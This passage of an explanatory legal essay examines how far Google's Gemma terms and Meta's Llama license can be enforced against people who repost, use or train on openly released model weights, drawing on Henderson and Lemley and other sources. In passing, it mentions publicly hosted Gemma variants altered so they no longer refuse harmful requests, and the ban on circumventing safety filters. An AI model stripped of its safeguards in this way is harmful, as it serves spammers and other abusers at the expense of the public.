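D's position changes most under Meta's license. Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to train or improve another model, and then distributes that model, must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of a developer who trains a model on a synthetic dataset from Llama 3.1 and names it "Llama Xxxx". "Built with Llama" is not required in this case, because the new model may not contain or be based on Llama. The license applies the use policy to the "use of the Llama Materials",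 which covers generating the dataset but does not appear to cover later use of the new model. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses restricted using outputs to train other models, which Meta has allowed only since Llama 3.1.

In its *Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines*, Google asks developers not to use "gemma" in a model's name and to mention it in the description instead. If D used Gemma's outputs, D should therefore leave Google's brand out of the gardening model's name, but may have to impose Google's entire list of forbidden uses. If D had used Llama's outputs, the model would probably not need Meta's list of forbidden uses, although its name would have to include Meta's brand.

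## Whether the policy can be enforced once weights circulate

Google can enforce the policy against a downloader only if it learns of a violation, has a legal claim against that person, and has a remedy that works on someone who already has the files. In the chain above, Google's ability to meet these conditions differs considerably between B, who reposted a modified Gemma without the Terms, and C, who used B's copy to write spam.

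### Detection

A downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer. Meta says in its FAQ that it cannot access or use the inputs and outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless someone gives them to Meta or publishes them. Google is in the same position when people run Gemma on their own machines.

In the Terms, Google nevertheless reserved the right to restrict "(remotely or otherwise)" any use that it reasonably believes breaks the agreement. The operator of a hosted service can do this by blocking a user, but Google has no obvious way to restrict a file on someone's laptop. A developer could try to release weights that run only in software that checks for permission, but users would probably get around this. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) points out that people can switch to other software or write their own. Google's right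 is also limited by law, so it presumably doesn't allow Google to break into a computer and delete a model. The word "otherwise" may just refer to sending a letter or filing a lawsuit.

Google therefore depends on what becomes public, so it can find missing Terms much more easily than harmful use. B's repost is on a public page, where anyone can see that the Terms are missing. C's spam may reach thousands of inboxes, but recipients can't tell which model generated it.

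If C had used a hosted copy of Gemma 3, the host could have inspected the requests and noticed the spam. But this monitoring would also expose lawful users' confidential material to the host.

### Whether B and C agreed to the Terms

California law governs the Terms, and disputes go to the state and federal courts of Santa Clara County. Federal courts there follow the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States. Henderson and Lemley describe how that court classified online agreements in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). It enforces "clickwrap" agreements, which require the user to click to agree, but not "browsewrap" terms, which a company merely posts on its site. Pages that display a notice near a sign-in button fall between the two.

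The license prompt on the official Hugging Face page is a clickwrap agreement, so Google has a strong argument that people who download Gemma there are bound by the license. Reposted copies often have no such prompt.

B got the model from A, who published it with the Terms and told users about the restrictions. If A's page required users to click to accept the Terms, B is in much the same position as someone who used the official page. If it only displayed the Terms, B could argue that downloading a file isn't agreement. Google could answer that B had clear notice, and evidence that B deliberately removed the Terms before reposting the model would help prove that.

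C's page had no terms. Under Google's wording, use counts as acceptance, but people can't normally accept an offer they don't know about. Even browsewrap involves a link that the user could have found. The clause choosing California law doesn't establish acceptance either, because it is part of the contract that C denies making.

Google could send C the Terms and argue that any further use counts as acceptance. C could reply that the model was already on the computer and that using it required no permission from Google. Whether C is right depends largely on copyright.

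### Claims against people outside the contract

Google might try to enforce a contract it did not sign. California law lets an outsider enforce an agreement that the parties made expressly for the outsider's benefit. If a company hosts Gemma 3 and writes the use restrictions into its customer contract, as the flow-down clause requires, Google could argue that the restrictions are there for Google's benefit and sue a customer directly. The host could answer that it included them only to meet its own obligations.

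This argument doesn't apply to C, who made no agreement with B or anyone else. Henderson and Lemley add that courts disfavor restrictions that bind later users of a product. The exceptions Henderson and Lemley describe generally involve terms attached to a particular object or piece of software, but B had removed the terms.

B is the easier target because, if B accepted the Terms, reposting the model without them was a breach whether or not C sent any spam. But C's spam mainly harmed the people who received it, and Google would struggle to show how much B's omission had cost Google.

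### Whether a new version of the policy binds old users

Google reserved the right to update the policy, though it has apparently never done so. Suppose it added a ban on military use a year after B downloaded A's model. Google could argue that B agreed to later versions in advance, because the contract reserves Google's right to update the policy. It could also argue that B accepts the current version each time B runs the model.

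B could point out that the clause on updates in the Google Terms covers updates to Gemma, not to the contract. Under another clause, the agreement contains all the terms between the parties and replaces their other agreements "as of the date of acceptance". B would read this as keeping the policy as it stood on that date. The wording isn't conclusive, because clauses like this mainly stop people from relying on earlier side deals.

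B's better argument is lack of notice. Google did not promise to announce changes, and someone who runs a model offline has no reason to keep checking a web page. A court would probably hesitate to enforce a new ban against B unless Google had told B about it. A person who received the policy as fixed text, as in Mozilla's package, would have an even stronger case. C may never have accepted even the original policy, in which case Google would have no agreement with C to update.

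### Copyright in the weights

A contract binds only the people who agree to it, but a copyright owner can sue anyone who copies a work without permission. If Google owned a copyright in Gemma's weights, C would have needed a license to download them, and the Terms are the only license Google offers. C would then have to admit either to accepting the Terms and breaking the policy or to copying the weights without permission. Open-source licenses get much of their force from this dilemma. Without copyright, C can deny having agreed to the Terms and keep using the model.

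Henderson and Lemley think US copyright probably doesn't protect weights. Copyright requires a human author. Developers choose the training data and methods, but a largely automated process sets the billions of numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning an input into an output.

The best argument that copyright protects model weights compares them to ordinary software. Courts protect compiled programs even though people can't read them, and someone who downloads Gemma copies the entire file. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiled program is a translation of code that a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights in any form. This is a good answer for most of a model's weights, but it is less decisive where developers deliberately shaped particular behaviors. Henderson and Lemley argue that such edits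 affect only a small part of what a model does.

Google could also compare itself to the editor of an anthology, who can own a copyright in a creative selection of other people's work. Henderson and Lemley doubt that filtering scraped web pages is creative enough. The argument would be awkward for Google because it implies that the model contains its training data, which many copyright owners allege when they sue AI companies.

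Courts in Munich and London have since disagreed about that allegation. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, the Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics, while the UK High Court rejected Getty Images' argument that Stability AI's model was an "infringing copy". These cases concern the rights of people whose work went into training and don't decide whether the developer owns a copyright in the resulting model.

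A Chinese case comes closer. On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court protected an image-transformation model owned by Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, against the company behind a competing app. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court relied on unfair-competition law and held that copyright law did not protect the model. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) calls the ruling the first in China to treat a model's structure and parameters as protected competitive interests. The ruling doesn't bind American courts, and a similar claim would fit C poorly because C is a spammer rather than a competitor.

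Only some breaches of the Terms would infringe copyright. American courts distinguish conditions on a copyright license from separate promises about how to behave. Google allowed redistribution only "if you meet all of the following conditions", so reposting the weights without the Terms would probably infringe. The ban on prohibited uses looks more like a promise, so a properly licensed user who used Gemma to write spam might face only a contract claim.

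### When copyright law overrides the contract

Google could lose a contract claim even against someone who clicked "agree". The federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright, a rule known as preemption. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because otherwise a company could use a contract to regain the control that Congress had denied it.

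Courts disagree about how far this rule reaches. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit reasoned that a contract claim differs from a copyright claim because it requires an agreement. The Second Circuit was stricter when Genius, a lyrics website that did not own the lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. The court held that the Copyright Act preempted the claim. Google would prefer the Seventh Circuit's approach if it sued over Gemma.

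The Ninth Circuit's position is less clear, but a 2024 decision by Judge William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, is unfavorable to Google. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, he refused to let X use mass terms of service to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users. He distinguished X's use of those terms from privacy laws, which serve a different purpose from copyright.

Henderson and Lemley think bans on harmful use have a better chance of being enforced than bans on competition, because a rule against malware or impersonation protects the public and doesn't just control copying. By that reasoning, Google's ban on spam is one of its safer items. The ban on infringing other people's rights is weaker. Henderson and Lemley discuss a similar Midjourney term and find it odd that an AI company could sue its users for infringing someone else's copyright. They also expect vague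 terms to face more scrutiny, which could make the item on "unfair or adverse impacts" harder to enforce.

Google's attempt to cover models trained on Gemma's outputs may be even weaker, because it restricts what people make from text in which Google claims no rights. D, who trained a small model on gardening answers, would therefore have a preemption argument as well as the arguments about definitions.

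Henderson and Lemley use the word "mirage" in their title, but they accept that some specific restrictions may hold up against users who actually agreed to them. If a company accepted the terms on the official page and then built a phishing tool with Gemma 3, Google would have a recognizable contract, a clear breach and a restriction that has little to do with copying. Google could still lose, but its case would be much stronger than its case against C.

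### What Google could do about a violation

A user must delete the model after termination, but the Terms give Google no right to inspect anyone's computer, so Google would have to take C's word for the deletion. The Terms also set no fixed penalty, so Google would have to prove a loss, which is difficult for a company that gives the model away. A court order to stop would be more useful because a judge can punish disobedience, but Google would first have to identify C.

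Asking a hosting platform to remove a copy is quicker. Henderson and Lemley describe how Meta sent copyright takedown requests over unofficial copies of Llama in 2023, then gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the requests. Google would face the same uncertainty about whether there is a copyright to enforce. But a platform can also remove a model under its own rules, and Google could make the simple complaint that B did not include the Terms. Removal would prevent new downloads from B's page but would not affect the copy on C's computer.

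Google has much more control over hosted services than over downloaded weights. It can suspend users of its own services, and a company that offers Gemma 3 to customers is easy to identify and has a business to protect. In November 2025, Google reportedly removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had generated defamatory claims about her. Google was changing its own product rather than penalizing a user for breaking the policy, and people who had already downloaded the weights could still run the model.

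### The enforcement record

In 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms. They considered image generators a perfect test, because the licenses for openly available models almost universally forbid making sexual images of real people without their consent, and people have used the models to do it anyway. Yet the lawsuit they cite came from the San Francisco City Attorney, who sued website owners under California's unfair-competition statute, which a public prosecutor can do without a contract with the defendant or a copyright in the weights.

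Google also has its own reason to avoid a test case. AI companies scrape websites whose terms often forbid it, and a ruling that made online terms easier to enforce could be used against them. Winning a case against a spammer could therefore harm Google more than the spam did. Henderson and Lemley suspect that this risk helps explain why YouTube, which Google owns, had not sued the companies that scrape its videos.

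In 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese military-linked researchers had used Llama despite Meta's ban on military use, and Meta had no technical way to take the model back. Gemma's restrictions are no harder to escape, and altered Gemma models that no longer refuse harmful requests are publicly hosted. Anyone can find these models, so they may remain available because Google has decided that removing them isn't worth the effort, or because it doubts that the alteration itself breaks the policy.

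Developers disclose little about how they enforce their use policies. Klyman cites the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford study that compared how much ten leading developers reveal about their models. All ten published their use policies, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. He also notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose their use policies but not to enforce them.

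### Evidence of lost license terms

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured "license drift", the loss of license obligations as models and datasets move into other projects. The researchers collected records for about 1.6 million models and selected 9,112 popular ones. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for Python files that mentioned these models, and kept those whose code ran the models rather than just naming them in a comment. This left 136,375 software projects, whose licenses they compared with those of the models.

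Researchers classed 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a project, or 35.5%, as violations. Most of these involved a model whose license was written for machine learning, often with use restrictions, and a project under a permissive license such as MIT or Apache 2.0. Only 0.4% of the links from such models led to a project with the same type of license.

These numbers probably overstate how often people break terms like Gemma's. A project's license usually covers the programmer's own code. Suppose a programmer publishes a recipe app under the MIT license, and the app downloads Gemma from Google's official page when someone installs it. The study would probably count a violation, even though the programmer hasn't redistributed Gemma or claimed that MIT covers it. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two other sets of compatibility rules to the same links, the violation rate fell to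 1.1% and 3.2%. They fairly object that those rules miss the restrictions in AI licenses, but the result still depends heavily on what counts as a violation. The study also has no separate figure for Gemma.

Its evidence about visibility is stronger. Someone who looks only at a project's license will often see no sign that the model inside has use restrictions. On Hugging Face itself, almost 70% of models carry no license, according to RedMonk's *Hugging Face Licensing* (2026). A missing license label doesn't cancel the original terms, but it makes it much easier to believe C's claim that it never saw them.

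### The case for terms that nobody enforces

Google's policy can influence people without a lawsuit. Klyman argues that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow clear rules despite gaps in enforcement. Companies with lawyers also have reason to comply because a lawsuit is expensive even for the side that wins. Henderson and Lemley say they have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and they cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts that courts would not enforce.

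Published restrictions also give hosting platforms a reason to remove a model and employees a reason to refuse a project. The restrictions record what Google considered unacceptable when it released the weights. A non-binding statement could serve some of these purposes, but a company's lawyers would take it less seriously.

This kind of deterrence mostly affects people who have little need of deterring. The lender that wants to automate loan decisions will ask its lawyers about the policy and may drop a lawful and useful product because the wording is unclear, whereas C will not ask anyone about the policy.

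Gemma's ban on circumventing safety filters has no exception for safety researchers, and Klyman reports that none of seven major developers with use policies offered researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for safety research. Without it, a cautious university may forbid an experiment that would have exposed a weakness, and criminals who ignore the policy can still exploit that weakness.

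Unenforced terms can also mislead lawmakers. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to make licensees preserve a system's ability to mark AI-generated content. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours. With open weights, the developer can meet that deadline while the altered model keeps running. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban specific harmful uses directly, because a law also applies to people who never agreed to a license.

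*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses reforms that would void problematic terms and penalize the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. Such a penalty would make it much less attractive to write broad bans and never test them in court. The Gemma terms most at risk would probably be the vague ones that are hard to enforce but can still worry a careful user, such as the ban on adverse impacts.
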